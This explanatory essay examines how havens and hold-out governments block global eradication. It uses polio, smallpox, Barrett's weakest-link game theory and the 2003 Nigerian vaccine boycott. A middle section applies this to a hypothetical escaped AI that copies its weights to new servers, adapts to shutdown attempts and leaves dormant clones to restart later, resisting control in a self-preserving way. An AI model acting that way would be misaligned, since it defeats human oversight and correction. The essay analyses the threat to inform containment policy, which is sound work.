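# Safe havens and non-cooperating jurisdictions as limits on global eradication

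## What eradication requires and what makes a place a haven

Eradication is the permanent, worldwide removal of something that spreads by itself. The idea is used mainly in public health, where campaigners over the past century or so have tried to eradicate seven human diseases (hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, polio and guinea worm) and have so far succeeded only with smallpox. The same goal comes up outside medicine for other things that copy themselves from place to place. For example, researchers have begun to ask whether governments could remove an AI system that had escaped from its developer and was copying itself between computers.

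Eradication fails if its target survives anywhere, because the target can then return to every place that removed it. A haven is a territory or network where the target survives because the people trying to remove it cannot act there. A hold-out is the government, armed group or company whose refusal or incapacity keeps those people out.

### Control, elimination and eradication

In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle set out the definitions of control, elimination and eradication that a workshop in Dahlem, Germany, agreed on in 1997. Control, or suppression, means holding a disease down to a locally acceptable level, which takes continued effort. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease. Elimination means zero new infections within a defined area, and it also takes continued effort because the infection can return from outside. Eradication means zero new infections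 worldwide, permanently, after which the effort can stop.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. In *Control and Eradication*, Miller, Barrett and Henderson complain that officials have promoted programmes for "eliminating" a disease "as a public health threat" when they meant reducing it to a low level. They distinguish control, which comes in degrees and costs money every year, from eradication, which independent inspectors either certify or don't.

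A country that has eliminated a disease may still have to bear the expense and harm of vaccination while the disease persists elsewhere. Most US states required smallpox vaccination for school entry until 1971, long after the disease had gone from the country, in case a traveller brought the virus in. The economist Scott Barrett notes in *Global Disease Eradication* that out of every million people who receive the smallpox vaccine, a few die and many others have severe reactions.

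The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) records that the policy from then on was to vaccinate only researchers at special risk. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States saves the total of all its contributions to the eradication campaign every 26 days, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it. The period is so short partly because the contributions were small. All the international donors together gave $98 million, while the countries where the disease was endemic spent $200 million.

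Polio has not yet been eradicated. The Americas stopped the spread of wild poliovirus (the naturally circulating virus, not strains descended from the live oral vaccine) in the early 1990s, but children there still need the vaccine because the virus persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

### How much protection is enough

An infection's reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that each existing one produces. Cases multiply when R is above 1, and the infection dies out if R stays below 1, because each round of transmission is smaller than the one before. R0 is the value of R when nobody is protected. Barrett gives an R0 of about 6 for polio and more than twice that for measles.

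Vaccination lowers R by taking away the people whom the infection could reach. Suppose a share p of the population is immune. Of the six people whom a polio carrier would otherwise have infected, only the fraction 1 − p can still catch it, so

R = (1 − p) × R0

Setting R equal to 1 and solving for p gives the critical coverage, the share of people who must be immune before the infection starts to die out:

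critical coverage = 1 − 1/R0

An infection dies out when the immune share of a population stays above 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the average number of people one case infects if nobody is immune. This threshold is about 83% for polio, with an R0 of 6, and about 92% for measles, with an R0 of 12. Eradication doesn't require vaccinating everyone, because immune people protect the rest.

A few percentage points of immunity above or below the threshold make a large difference. With 80% of people immune, polio has an R of 1.2, and 100 infections grow to roughly 620 after ten rounds of transmission, ignoring immunity gained from infection. With 90% immune, R is 0.6, and the expected number after ten rounds is below one.

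In practice the target is higher than 83%, because the formula assumes a perfect vaccine. If a vaccine protects nine in ten recipients, polio requires coverage of about 93%. R0 also varies with local conditions. Smallpox was harder to clear from the Indian subcontinent than from Africa, which Barrett attributes partly to population density.

The immunity threshold assumes that everybody mixes with everybody, and this is the assumption that matters most for havens. A country can have 95% of its people immune, well above the threshold, while the other 5% all live in the same few valleys. Hardly anyone in those valleys is immune, so R there is close to 6, and polio can keep circulating for as long as enough children are born there, despite the high national average. Barrett applies the same reasoning to the world. The country with the lowest coverage determines the outcome, so the world eradicates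 a disease only if every country eliminates it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and it gives the last country awkward incentives. Its neighbours stay exposed to importations, as when smallpox came back to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

A pocket of infection can be a haven only if it is big enough to sustain the disease. A disease that leaves its survivors immune needs a steady supply of new people to infect, mostly through births. Barrett cites a finding that measles stays endemic only in countries of at least half a million people. An isolated village of unvaccinated families can have a severe measles outbreak, but it can't keep the virus circulating for years on its own.

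### Four reasons why nobody can act

Many eradication campaigns have failed without any haven. The Rockefeller Foundation set out in 1915 to eradicate yellow fever, and by 1928 transmission in the Americas seemed to have stopped. Then cases reappeared, and by 1932 it was clear that a non-human source was reinfecting cleared areas. No government stood in the way. Dowdle accordingly puts three technical conditions first: a tool that interrupts transmission, a practical test for infection, and a germ that cannot live without humans. A haven is a different kind of obstacle, a place where the people who have effective tools cannot use them.

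Polio is now mostly in that position, and the last stretch has been long. *Polio Global update 12Aug2026* (2026) shows that worldwide wild cases fell to 6 in 2021, rose to 99 in 2024 and fell to 52 in 2025. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan by late October 2026, twice the country's count for all of 2025, and Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) adds 12 in Pakistan by early December. The two countries' combined total already exceeds the worldwide total for 2025. Case counts also understate how widely the virus is spreading. In one October update, *Polio This Week* (2026), published by GPEI, the international partnership that runs the campaign, listed one new case in Pakistan and eight environmental samples containing the virus, from three provinces.

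Why a place is closed matters a good deal, because it determines what might open it.

Sometimes the government has lost control of the territory. Pakistan's twelfth case was a five-year-old in Bannu, a north-western district that accounts for four of the year's cases. The national emergency centre told Xinhua that security-related limits on access had left children there unvaccinated. The government clearly wants to vaccinate, since it is sending teams to 167 districts in one week to reach more than 45 million children, but the teams lack safe passage in particular places. Poverty can have a similar effect without any fighting, and Dowdle lists countries with weak health systems among those that need special attention. Poverty is probably the easiest of these obstacles to overcome, since outside money and staff can help a lot.

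A government may also be able to act but not care enough to do so. From the 1930s the epidemiologist Fred Soper led an effort to clear *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries yellow fever, from the Americas. By 1961 he reported that he had largely succeeded, except in the United States, where the programme received little support. By the 1980s the mosquito had re-established itself in Central and South America. Miller and colleagues, who recount this history, do not trace the returning insects to the United States, so the case only suggests that American inaction contributed to their return. The United States could have cleared the mosquito, but it had not had a yellow fever epidemic since 1905 and had little reason of its own to spend the money.

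Other governments provide a haven because it brings in money. In the 1990s, as its phosphate mines were running out, the Pacific island state of Nauru sold licences to hundreds of banks that had no real presence on the island, and criminals laundered money through them. Nauru collected the licence fees, while the harm fell on other countries.

Some governments run the activity themselves and are unlikely to arrest the people who do it for them. US prosecutors charged in 2021 that hackers in North Korea's military intelligence service had stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

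These cases need different remedies. Threatening Pakistan with sanctions would not open the roads in Bannu, because that requires dealing with whoever controls them. Money or mild diplomatic pressure might well have been enough for the American mosquitoes. With Nauru, other countries had to make the licences cost more than they earned. When a government itself carries on the activity being eradicated, other countries can try deterrence, bargaining or force and, if those fail, improve their own defences.

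The line between governments that can't act and those that won't can blur. Officials in a lawless province may be taking a cut, and a government that profits from a problem has good reason to claim it can't do anything about it. Outsiders often have trouble telling the two apart, and if they guess wrong, they apply a remedy that does nothing.

### What an escaped AI would be

An escaped AI would consist of copies of an AI system running on computers without permission from its developer or any operator responsible for them. Copying the system means copying its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the leading openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary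 disk. To spread unaided, Barnett writes, an AI would need to be able to acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers, and adapt to attempts to shut it down. He adds that some systems with those abilities might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

The usual policy term, loss of control, has a slightly different meaning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An escaped AI would not meet this definition if its developer could track down and delete its copies in an afternoon, but it might well do so if some copies were in a haven.

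The reproduction number carries over fairly naturally to this case, as the average number of new copies that each running copy starts before somebody shuts it down. If that average stays below 1, the copies dwindle. Critical coverage carries over less well, because polio vaccine protects a child for years, while a server secured against one kind of break-in may be open to another, which an adaptive AI could search for.

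Dormant copies also make eradication harder. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave clones on scattered devices and restart once the emergency measures relax. He therefore separates containment, during which the AI may survive so long as it cannot operate freely, from a later step of neutralising the threat altogether. These steps roughly correspond to suppression and eradication in public health. Certifying eradication would be hard. The World Health Assembly accepted that smallpox was gone after two years of surveillance and searching following the last endemic case. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for confirming that every copy of a file is gone, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem".

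An AI that a government knowingly runs is not an escaped AI, however dangerous it may be. Other governments can put pressure on its operator, which has an economy, an army and other things it would rather not lose. With an escaped AI, they may have nothing similar to threaten. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect on an uncontrolled, self-preserving system.

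Other states would have to act on the machines where the copies run, or on the machines' owners. A state-run AI is closer to an arms-control problem. Barnett worries about military data centres and classified programmes that governments will not open to inspectors. He takes some hope from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

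Sheltering falls between the two. A government might discover copies on servers in its territory and leave them alone because they bring in money or its engineers hope to learn from them. That would make it a hold-out like Nauru. If it took over the copies and put them to work, they would have an operator again. These situations could look identical from abroad. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants playing senior US security officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

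### Every jurisdiction, or enough of them?

Eradicating a disease requires every country to cooperate, according to the economist Barrett. It is unclear whether removing an escaped AI would also require every jurisdiction, or only enough of them. Barnett, writing about the related problem of restraining AI development, thinks that diplomacy, economic pressure or threats of force might be enough to deal with a few states that refuse to comply. He also holds that restraint has to be global, because dangerous AI developed anywhere would threaten everyone. These positions are compatible if the cooperating states can pressure the last hold-outs into complying or contain them. But acting against machines in another country, as Gruetzemacher points out, requires either coordinating with its government or violating its sovereignty.

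The measles threshold also suggests that a hold-out might be too small to prevent eradication if it has too few suitable machines to sustain a population of copies. How far that holds depends on the hardware needed to run such a system, and it would apply only to running copies, since a dormant copy needs only a disk.

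## Why one hold-out can defeat everyone else

Barrett put the weakest-link problem into a small mathematical model in 2003. The model applies critical coverage, 1 − 1/R0, to each country separately. Write p1 for the immune share of the population in country 1, p2 for country 2, and so on up to pN for the last of the N countries where the disease circulates. The world eradicates the disease only if

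min(p1, p2, …, pN) ≥ 1 − 1/R0

where min picks out the smallest number in the list.

Suppose a disease like polio, in which each case infects six others when no one is immune, is spreading in ten countries of equal size. Its critical coverage is 83%. In nine of the countries 95% of people are immune, and in the tenth only 60% are, so average immunity is 91.5%, well above the threshold. If people from all ten countries mixed freely, R would be 0.085 × 6, or about 0.5, and the disease would die out. But people mostly meet others from their own country. In the tenth, 40% of people can still catch the disease, so R there is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the disease survives. The other nine can't make up for this by vaccinating more of their own people. If they went from 95% to 100%, the average would rise to 96%, but R in the tenth country would still be 2.4.

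Contact with well-protected foreigners may not reduce transmission within the tenth country enough to stop it. If people there have a fifth of their contacts abroad, each case still infects 0.8 × 2.4, or about 1.9, compatriots. Nearly three-fifths of their contacts would have to be abroad to bring that figure below 1.

The same thing happens inside countries, as in the earlier example of the unvaccinated valleys. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017), in *Lessons From the Polio Endgame*, simulated a population in which 95% of people received three doses of oral polio vaccine, apart from a less-vaccinated pocket one hundredth the size of the rest. They assumed an R0 of 10 and a vaccine that often fails to take, which put critical coverage at 92%. A completely isolated pocket needed the full 92%. Even when people in the pocket had a fifth of their contacts outside it, the virus died out only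 if coverage inside reached 63%. Barrett's condition should therefore be applied to communities rather than countries. The simulation tracks proportions rather than head counts, so it can't show when a pocket is too small to keep the virus going.

### Two stable outcomes

In Barrett's model, each government then chooses how much to vaccinate by weighing the cost of vaccination, including harm from the vaccine, against the cost of infections, some of which come from abroad. When neighbouring countries vaccinate more, fewer infections arrive, so the government does best to vaccinate a little less. If all governments reason this way, coverage can settle at a level too low to eliminate the disease anywhere and lower than would be best for them as a group.

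Clearing the disease from one country alone is a poor bargain at that point, because the country must keep vaccinating against importations. The sums change once everybody else has finished. The last government can then end the disease for good and stop paying. In the model, it will certainly do so if

one-off cost of reaching critical coverage ≤ yearly cost of living with the disease ÷ r

where r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the government marks down future savings. The yearly cost covers both infections and routine vaccination. At a discount rate of 5%, getting rid of a yearly cost of 6 is worth 120 today.

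Two outcomes can therefore be stable, one in which every country controls the disease but none eliminates it, and one in which every country eliminates it. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no government can do better by changing course alone. Every government may prefer a world without the disease and still have no reason to eliminate it first.

Barrett and Hoel (2007) add in *Optimal Disease Eradication* that when eradication is feasible, the best policy for the world is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a permanently high rate. A country just below the threshold could spend slightly more for a short time and then stop vaccinating. A hold-out removes that option, so the nine countries at 95% have to keep paying for high coverage permanently.

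### Why agreeing to finish may not be enough

Barrett's most important result is that governments that agree to eradicate a disease together won't always succeed, even if the benefits to the world far exceed the costs. He argues that the last government left to act considers only its own gain, not what every other country would save by ending vaccination. That gain also shrinks as the others clear the disease, because infections stop arriving from abroad.

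Suppose a disease costs a country 6 units a year while it circulates everywhere, half of that because of infections from abroad. At a 5% discount rate, a world free of the disease is worth 120 units to its government. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the yearly cost falls to 3 units, so eliminating it at home is worth only 60. If elimination costs 100, a government that would have agreed to eradication at the start now has good reason to stop.

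Something like this happened with smallpox in Ethiopia, one of the last countries to have the disease. As *Towards the endgame and beyond* recounts, famine was a much bigger problem there than smallpox, which was circulating in a mild form.

In a later article, *Eradication versus control*, Barrett sorted diseases by whether the last country would eliminate the disease once all others had. If it would, eradication is a coordination game, and each government needs only to know that the others will finish. If it would not, even though the world as a whole would gain from eradication, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to enforce eradication. Barrett also covers the easy cases, in which eradication isn't worth its cost to the world or every country would eliminate the disease whatever the others did.

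WHO cannot enforce eradication. Its constitution lets it adopt regulations against the international spread of disease, but not punish states that ignore them. Barrett counted only two times that WHO had adopted such regulations by the time he wrote. WHO's polio staff relied instead on publicly naming governments that were not making enough effort.

### Assurance, payment and penalty

To illustrate Barrett's distinction with invented numbers, suppose nine countries have cleared a disease or soon will, and clearing it from the tenth would cost that country's government 100.

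If the tenth government's own gain from eradication is 120, it comes out 20 ahead by finishing and doesn't need any outside money. But it gets the 120 only if the other nine finish too. If it thinks the chance of that is less than five in six, its expected gain is below the 100 that finishing costs, and it does better to wait. It needs assurance that the others will finish, which could come from reliable case counts, outside inspectors and a common timetable.

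If finishing costs the hold-out 100 and eradication saves it only 60, it would lose 40 by finishing, even if it were certain that the others would finish too. Assurance is therefore not enough, and it needs a payment of at least 40. If eradication would save each of the other nine 50, any one of them could pay the 40 alone and still gain 10.

Suppose the government also earns 200 from the haven, as Nauru earned licence fees from its shell banks. Finishing would then cost it 300 in total and bring in 60, so the others would have to pay it at least 240. Together, the other nine countries would save 450, so they could pay this and still gain. But no single country would pay 240 to save 50, so they have to share the bill, and each would like the others to pay it. If each stood to save only 20, their combined savings would be 180, which is less than the payment needed.

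That leaves a penalty, which would have to cost the government more than 240 if used alone. A mixture would also work, such as a payment of 100 and a threatened penalty of just over 140. A threat costs very little if it succeeds, whereas a payment costs most when it succeeds and may also encourage other governments to open havens of their own.

The early years of the smallpox campaign allow a rough comparison of assurance and payment. In 1960 a WHO conference urged all countries where the disease was endemic to synchronise their campaigns, which amounted to an offer of assurance. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, this spurred some countries to act, but Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes. Dedicated funding in 1967, even in small amounts, was critical in getting countries to expand their programmes. Some of the reluctant governments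 were apparently in the same position as the government with a gain of 60.

Penalties are harder to arrange in public health than in environmental treaties. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* borrows from the theory of those treaties, in which members of a voluntary coalition reward countries that join by cutting pollution further and punish those that leave by cutting it less. The equivalent punishment for a disease would be to vaccinate fewer of one's own children, which few governments could credibly threaten. A useful penalty has to come from outside the campaign, through trade, aid or access to banks.

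### When no single authority can deliver the territory

In all three examples there is somebody to reassure, pay or threaten. Suppose instead that the tenth government wants to eradicate the disease and vaccinates everyone it can reach, but two armed groups each hold a valley. As in Bannu, neither paying nor penalising the government would open those valleys to vaccinators. *Immunization Campaigns Need Political Support* (Kennedy and Michailidou, 2016) concludes that a campaign must win over the "de facto political leaders", whether they run a recognised state or a militant organisation.

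Two groups are harder to deal with than one. Either can keep the disease going by itself, so a deal with one is worth nothing without a deal with the other. Each group can reason that its consent is worth up to the full 450 that the other nine countries would save, so their demands may add up to more than that. Where a valley changes hands every few months, or nobody controls it, a deal may not last long enough for repeated rounds of vaccination.

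A government can also fail to eliminate a disease even when it controls its whole territory and has strong reasons to finish. Barrett estimates that India gained about $150 million a year from the end of smallpox, against an extra cost of about $17 million for eliminating it. India had tried to eliminate the disease on its own and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial expertise. In terms of the toy cases, its gain was well above the cost, but assurance would not have been enough without skilled help.

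### How well the assumptions hold

Barrett's 2003 model assumes that all countries are identical, so, as he points out, it has no stable outcome in which some countries eliminate a disease and others don't. Yet polio and measles have both been in that state for decades. Many rich countries had eliminated measles by the early 2000s, while it was killing about 750,000 children a year in poorer ones. The model explains why a last country might stop short of elimination, but not why so many others would have eliminated the disease before it.

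Barrett drops the assumption in his later work. He argues that rich countries gain so much from ending vaccination that they have reason to help pay for elimination in poor countries, and that they need to pay only part of the cost because poor countries also benefit.

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, took this further with a general weakest-link model in which countries differ in how much virus control they want. The country that wants the least control can block anything above its preferred level, and it won't stay in a treaty that demands more unless the other members compensate it. With compensation, at least one effective treaty is always stable. A treaty among all countries can also be stable if one of them wants control far more than the rest and pays accordingly. Inequality between countries therefore makes cooperation easier in their model, but the conditions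 that make a treaty stable also tend to make its gains small.

Assurance may be harder to provide than Barrett's coordination game implies. In a standard laboratory version of the game, eight players each pick a number from 1 to 7, and everybody's payoff depends on the lowest number picked. If all choose 7, each earns 130. A player who chooses 1 gets 70 for certain, and one who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 gets only 10. The players' interests coincide completely, so theory suggests that they should all choose 7, but the average choice falls below 2 after repeated rounds.

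This can happen even when no player is selfish or foolish. If each of the other seven players is 90% likely to choose 7, the chance that all seven will is only 48%. When players could form teams that needed every member's confirmation and then adopted the lowest number any member proposed, the minimum rose, typically to between 4 and 7. Governments can inspect one another's progress and negotiate for years, so they probably have less difficulty than the laboratory players did, but even with 120 to gain a government might reasonably hesitate.

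The assumption that each country has one decision-maker is even weaker. Barrett himself suggested in 2004 that polio eradication might depend on the Nigerian state of Kano, and three northern Nigerian states had boycotted the vaccine in 2003.

The model also leaves out bargaining. Its last government finishes only if it gains by doing so, and never demands money for something it would have done anyway. A real government that would gain 120 could claim it would gain only 60, and the others might well pay, because they stand to lose 450 if it refuses. The payment rule Caparrós and Finus use avoids haggling by giving each member what it would earn outside the treaty plus a fixed share of the surplus, but this works only if everybody knows what each country really stands to gain.

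Some evidence suggests that ransom has not been a large problem in disease eradication. Barrett reports that in the early 2000s even the poorest countries were paying between a quarter and a half of the local costs of the polio campaign. They would hardly have done so if they were holding out for the highest price. But ransom may be a larger problem when a haven earns money for its government.

If the last country has the strongest bargaining position, a campaign might do better to begin with the hardest places, while it still has money and enthusiasm. Economists don't seem to have studied this. The systematic review *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication* looked for analyses of whether to start where transmission is most intense and found none.

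### What Barrett changed later

Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, found that raising money for the smallpox campaign was a struggle and that the campaign very nearly failed, although the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the costs. This record led Barrett to doubt the theory's optimism about money. In theory, free riding should not have threatened the financing, because the United States would have gained by paying the whole international bill alone, just as any of the nine countries would at a price of 40. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes part of the trouble to free riding among the donors. So even a small payment that clearly benefits the payer may arrive late or not at all, and the larger sums needed to buy out a profitable haven would presumably be harder to raise.

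Barrett concluded that polio's weakest-link problem continues after the last case. *Polio Eradication* (Barrett, 2009) describes eradication as a gamble that depends on a long chain of weakest links, and singles out the plan to stop using the live oral vaccine as a crucial vulnerability. The weakened virus in that vaccine can spread from child to child and occasionally regains the ability to paralyse, so a country that kept using it after eradication would endanger the countries that had stopped vaccinating. The hold-out could be a government still trying to protect its children. Barrett proposes making the killed vaccine, which can't spread, cheaper for poor countries. *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game* (2013) models the choice between live vaccine, killed vaccine and none, and works out when all countries would be willing to stop vaccinating.

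Countries tried a partial version of this in April and May 2016, when they jointly withdrew the type 2 strain from the oral vaccine. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens report that surveillance that year found vaccine-derived type 2 viruses in northern Nigeria and in Pakistan's Balochistan province. In Borno, in north-eastern Nigeria, fighting had kept vaccinators and surveillance teams out of some areas before the withdrawal.

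## How an unvaccinated region reinfects other countries: Nigeria after 2003

Infected travellers keep carrying a disease abroad from a region where it persists. The harm they do depends mainly on how many people are immune in the places they reach.

### What happens to an imported infection

Suppose one infected traveller arrives in a country where each case infects R others on average. Even when R is above 1, the infection can die out by luck, because the first few carriers may happen to infect nobody. In the simplest model of this, which mathematicians call a branching process, each carrier either infects somebody else next or recovers first, and the odds are R to 1 in favour of infecting. Let q be the chance that the whole chain eventually dies out. If the traveller recovers first, which has probability 1/(1 + R), the chain is over. Otherwise there are now two carriers, and both of their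 chains have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = 1/(1 + R) + R/(1 + R) × q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 1/R, and the second applies when R is above 1.

At R = 1.5, an importation dies out two times in three, but a haven exports the virus repeatedly. The chance that ten independent importations all die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%, so the chance that at least one starts an outbreak is about 98%.

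When R is below 1, every chain of transmission dies out. Counting the traveller's own infection, a chain includes an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) infections, or about 1.4 when R = 0.3.

With an R0 of 6, each polio case infects an average of 1.5 other people where 75% of the population is immune, and 0.3 where 95% is. Ten infected travellers would almost certainly start an outbreak in a country with 75% immunity, but would lead to only about four further infections in one with 95%. Officials there might never notice those infections, since fewer than 1% of polio infections cause paralysis (Bammeke, Adamu and colleagues, 2023, *Descriptive epidemiology of poliomyelitis cases due to wild poliovirus type 1*).

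If a few carriers infect many people and most infect nobody, chains of infection die out by chance more often than the formula predicts. But a traveller may arrive in a poorly vaccinated pocket where R is far above the national average.

### Why Kano stopped vaccinating

In 2003 Nigeria was one of six countries where polio was still endemic. On 21 July an umbrella group of Muslim organisations met in the north, and one of the emirs, the region's traditional rulers, passed on his people's fear that the polio campaign was a scheme to depopulate Muslim countries. *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria* (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009) recounts that some senior emirs tried to dismiss this fear. But Datti Ahmed, a Kano doctor who headed the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, told reporters he suspected that the vaccine contained HIV and substances that cause infertility.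 Within weeks several northern states had halted the campaign.

Accounts differ on how many Nigerian states boycotted polio vaccination in 2003. Kaufmann and Feldbaum count three, as does Jegede (2007), in *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?*, who names Kano, Zamfara and Kaduna. Ghinai, Willott and colleagues (2013), in *Listening to the rumours*, add Bauchi and Niger to make five, and Bammeke and colleagues count four. Some states skipped only certain vaccination rounds or stopped work only in some areas, which may explain the disagreement. By March 2004 every state except Kano had rejoined the national campaigns. Kano rejoined that summer, after about a year.

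The rumours were false, but Kano had reasons to distrust foreign medicine. During a meningitis epidemic there in 1996, the American company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic on 200 children, giving half of them the new drug and half the standard one. Five children died on the new drug and six on the standard one, so the new drug did not obviously do worse. But thirty families sued in New York in 2001, alleging that Pfizer had experimented on their children without consent, and a Nigerian government panel, whose report leaked in 2006, called the trial illegal. Pfizer denied that anyone involved had put a patient's health at risk. The affair was back in the news from April 2003 because of a court case, and Ahmed cited it when he called for a halt to polio vaccination.

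Also in April 2003, President Olusegun Obasanjo, a Christian from the south-west, won re-election against Muhammadu Buhari, a Muslim northerner. Kano elected Ibrahim Shekarau, from Buhari's party, as governor. Shekarau owed some of his support to Ahmed's council and had a political interest in making things difficult for Obasanjo. Nigerian states run primary health care, including immunisation, so he could stop a federal campaign in Kano by issuing a directive. He argued publicly that losing up to ten children to polio was a lesser evil than making huge numbers of girls infertile.

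One WHO official told Ghinai and colleagues that vaccination had become a "pawn" in a strategy to get more money from the federal government. If so, this was a modest example of the ransom that Barrett's model leaves out, although the demand was made of Nigeria's own government rather than the countries at risk of importing polio. John Campbell, the US ambassador at the time, thought the boycott was mostly about the north's disaffection with Obasanjo, and that local leaders had given in to popular fear somewhat reluctantly.

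Many parents also found the campaign suspicious. Only 4% of children in northern Nigeria had received all their routine vaccinations in 2003, and people struggled to get basic medicines at their clinics. Yet strangers kept coming to the door with free drops against one disease. Ahmed asked why the donors, if they were sincere, did not help with diseases that killed more people.

### Where the virus went

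Nigeria's wild polio cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 355 in 2003 and 792 in 2004. From 2002 to 2005, the virus re-entered 21 countries that had been free of polio, according to a 2006 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Resurgence of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 Transmission and Consequences of Importation*. The virus was traced to Nigeria in 18 of these countries and to India in the other three, Angola, Lebanon and Nepal.

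Laboratories traced the spread of poliovirus by sequencing the gene for one of its shell proteins. The virus mutates as it spreads, so two samples with nearly identical sequences must share a recent ancestor, and with enough samples, researchers can reconstruct which countries infected which. The virus went directly from Nigeria to Benin, Botswana, Burkina Faso, Cameroon and Chad, and through neighbouring countries to six more. In mid-2004 it passed from Chad to Sudan. From Sudan it reached Eritrea, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Yemen, then spread from Saudi Arabia to Indonesia and from Yemen to Somalia.

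Four of the resulting outbreaks exceeded 100 cases: Yemen (478), Indonesia (299), Somalia (154) and Sudan (146). None of these countries borders Nigeria. In 2005, countries with imported outbreaks reported 1,000 cases, 54% of the world total and more than the six endemic countries combined.

The virus died out quickly in some countries and not in others, roughly as the importation model would predict. In eight of the 21, it caused only isolated cases or spread for less than six months. Median coverage with three doses of vaccine was 83% in those eight and 52% in the other thirteen. If 52% of people were immune, R would be about 2.9 and an importation would die out only about one time in three, whereas at 83% immunity, R would be close to 1. These figures are rough because routine coverage leaves out doses from mass campaigns and includes children in whom the vaccine failed. Countries with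 low coverage also tend to have weak health services, which may have made them slower to stop outbreaks.

Most of the thirteen countries had let their protection lapse by stopping large vaccination campaigns soon after getting rid of polio, for lack of money. Yemen had held its last national campaign in 2002, and Indonesia had gone two and a half years without a supplementary one. Somalia, by contrast, had held campaigns every year, including four national rounds between February and July 2005, but polio still spread through Mogadishu, where years of conflict had made it hard to run campaigns properly.

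Delays in vaccination made the outbreaks worse. The median time from the first paralysed child to the first large vaccination round was 92 days. In Indonesia, another 99 children developed polio before the first local round, and the total had reached 252 by the time the national campaign began.

It is harder to say how much of this the boycott caused. An earlier report, CDC's *Wild Poliovirus Importations*, attributes the first wave of exports largely to the suspended campaigns. But the virus had reached Burkina Faso in 2002, and it first reached Chad in August 2003, when the bans had barely begun. Nigeria's cases had also been climbing since 2000, when it recorded only 29. The north was evidently exporting polio before the bans, because so few of its children were immune. The boycott probably increased the exports and prolonged them.

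Kaufmann and Feldbaum estimate that controlling the international outbreak cost more than $500 million, paid by other governments and the polio campaign's donors. Together, polioviruses exported from northern Nigeria and northern India paralysed more than 1,500 children in previously polio-free countries.

### What a longer record adds

Nigeria also exported poliovirus outside those years. *Historical and current spatiotemporal patterns of wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus spread* (da Silva Candido, Dellicour and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the family tree of 1,572 wild type 1 viruses collected over several decades. The paper estimates that Nigeria was the source of about 21 exports in the branch covering mainly West and Central Africa between 1985 and 2014, against six or seven for Chad, the next largest source. This figure counts movements in the tree and matches CDC's 21 countries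 only by coincidence. About 74% of Nigeria's exports went to its immediate neighbours, and movement between any two countries went mostly one way. The sequences cover only about 0.2% of the wild type 1 cases reported worldwide from 1980 to 2015, so the tree surely misses many exports, and some apparently direct links may have passed through countries that supplied no samples.

The same researchers studied two outbreaks of type 2 virus descended from the oral vaccine, both of which began in northern Nigeria. The first, from Jigawa state, spread mostly abroad. During its peak, the median estimated immunity among young children was 73% in the affected districts of Nigeria and 0.3% in the affected districts of other countries, where hardly anyone had received type 2 vaccine since its withdrawal in 2016. The second, from Zamfara, began after those countries had vaccinated in response to the first,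 and it stayed mostly inside Nigeria. International borders were associated with slower spread in the second outbreak and slightly faster spread in the first.

A border seems to slow polio only if the people behind it are immune. Da Silva Candido and colleagues favour this explanation but could not test it formally, because their software could not handle immunity levels that changed over time. Two outbreaks are also a small sample. Still, the pattern matches CDC's comparison from twenty years earlier, which used different countries and a different strain.

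### How the boycott ended

Officials first tried to settle the matter with laboratory tests. In October 2003 the federal government set up a committee that sent vaccine samples abroad. Ahmed's council rejected the committee's findings, saying Muslims had too little say on it. The government then added Muslim members but none from the council, which rejected that arrangement too. By February 2004 the government had agreed to send state and religious representatives to watch tests in South Africa, India and Indonesia.

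The tests in India did not produce agreement either. Haruna Kaita, the Nigerian pharmacy professor who led the team there, announced that he had found traces of oestrogen in the vaccine. GPEI attributed the result to impurities in the water used for testing, and said that even the amounts Kaita claimed would not affect health. Kaita called that explanation absurd. In 2011 he was still complaining that the polio authorities had turned a simple question into a media war by refusing to engage scientifically with northerners.

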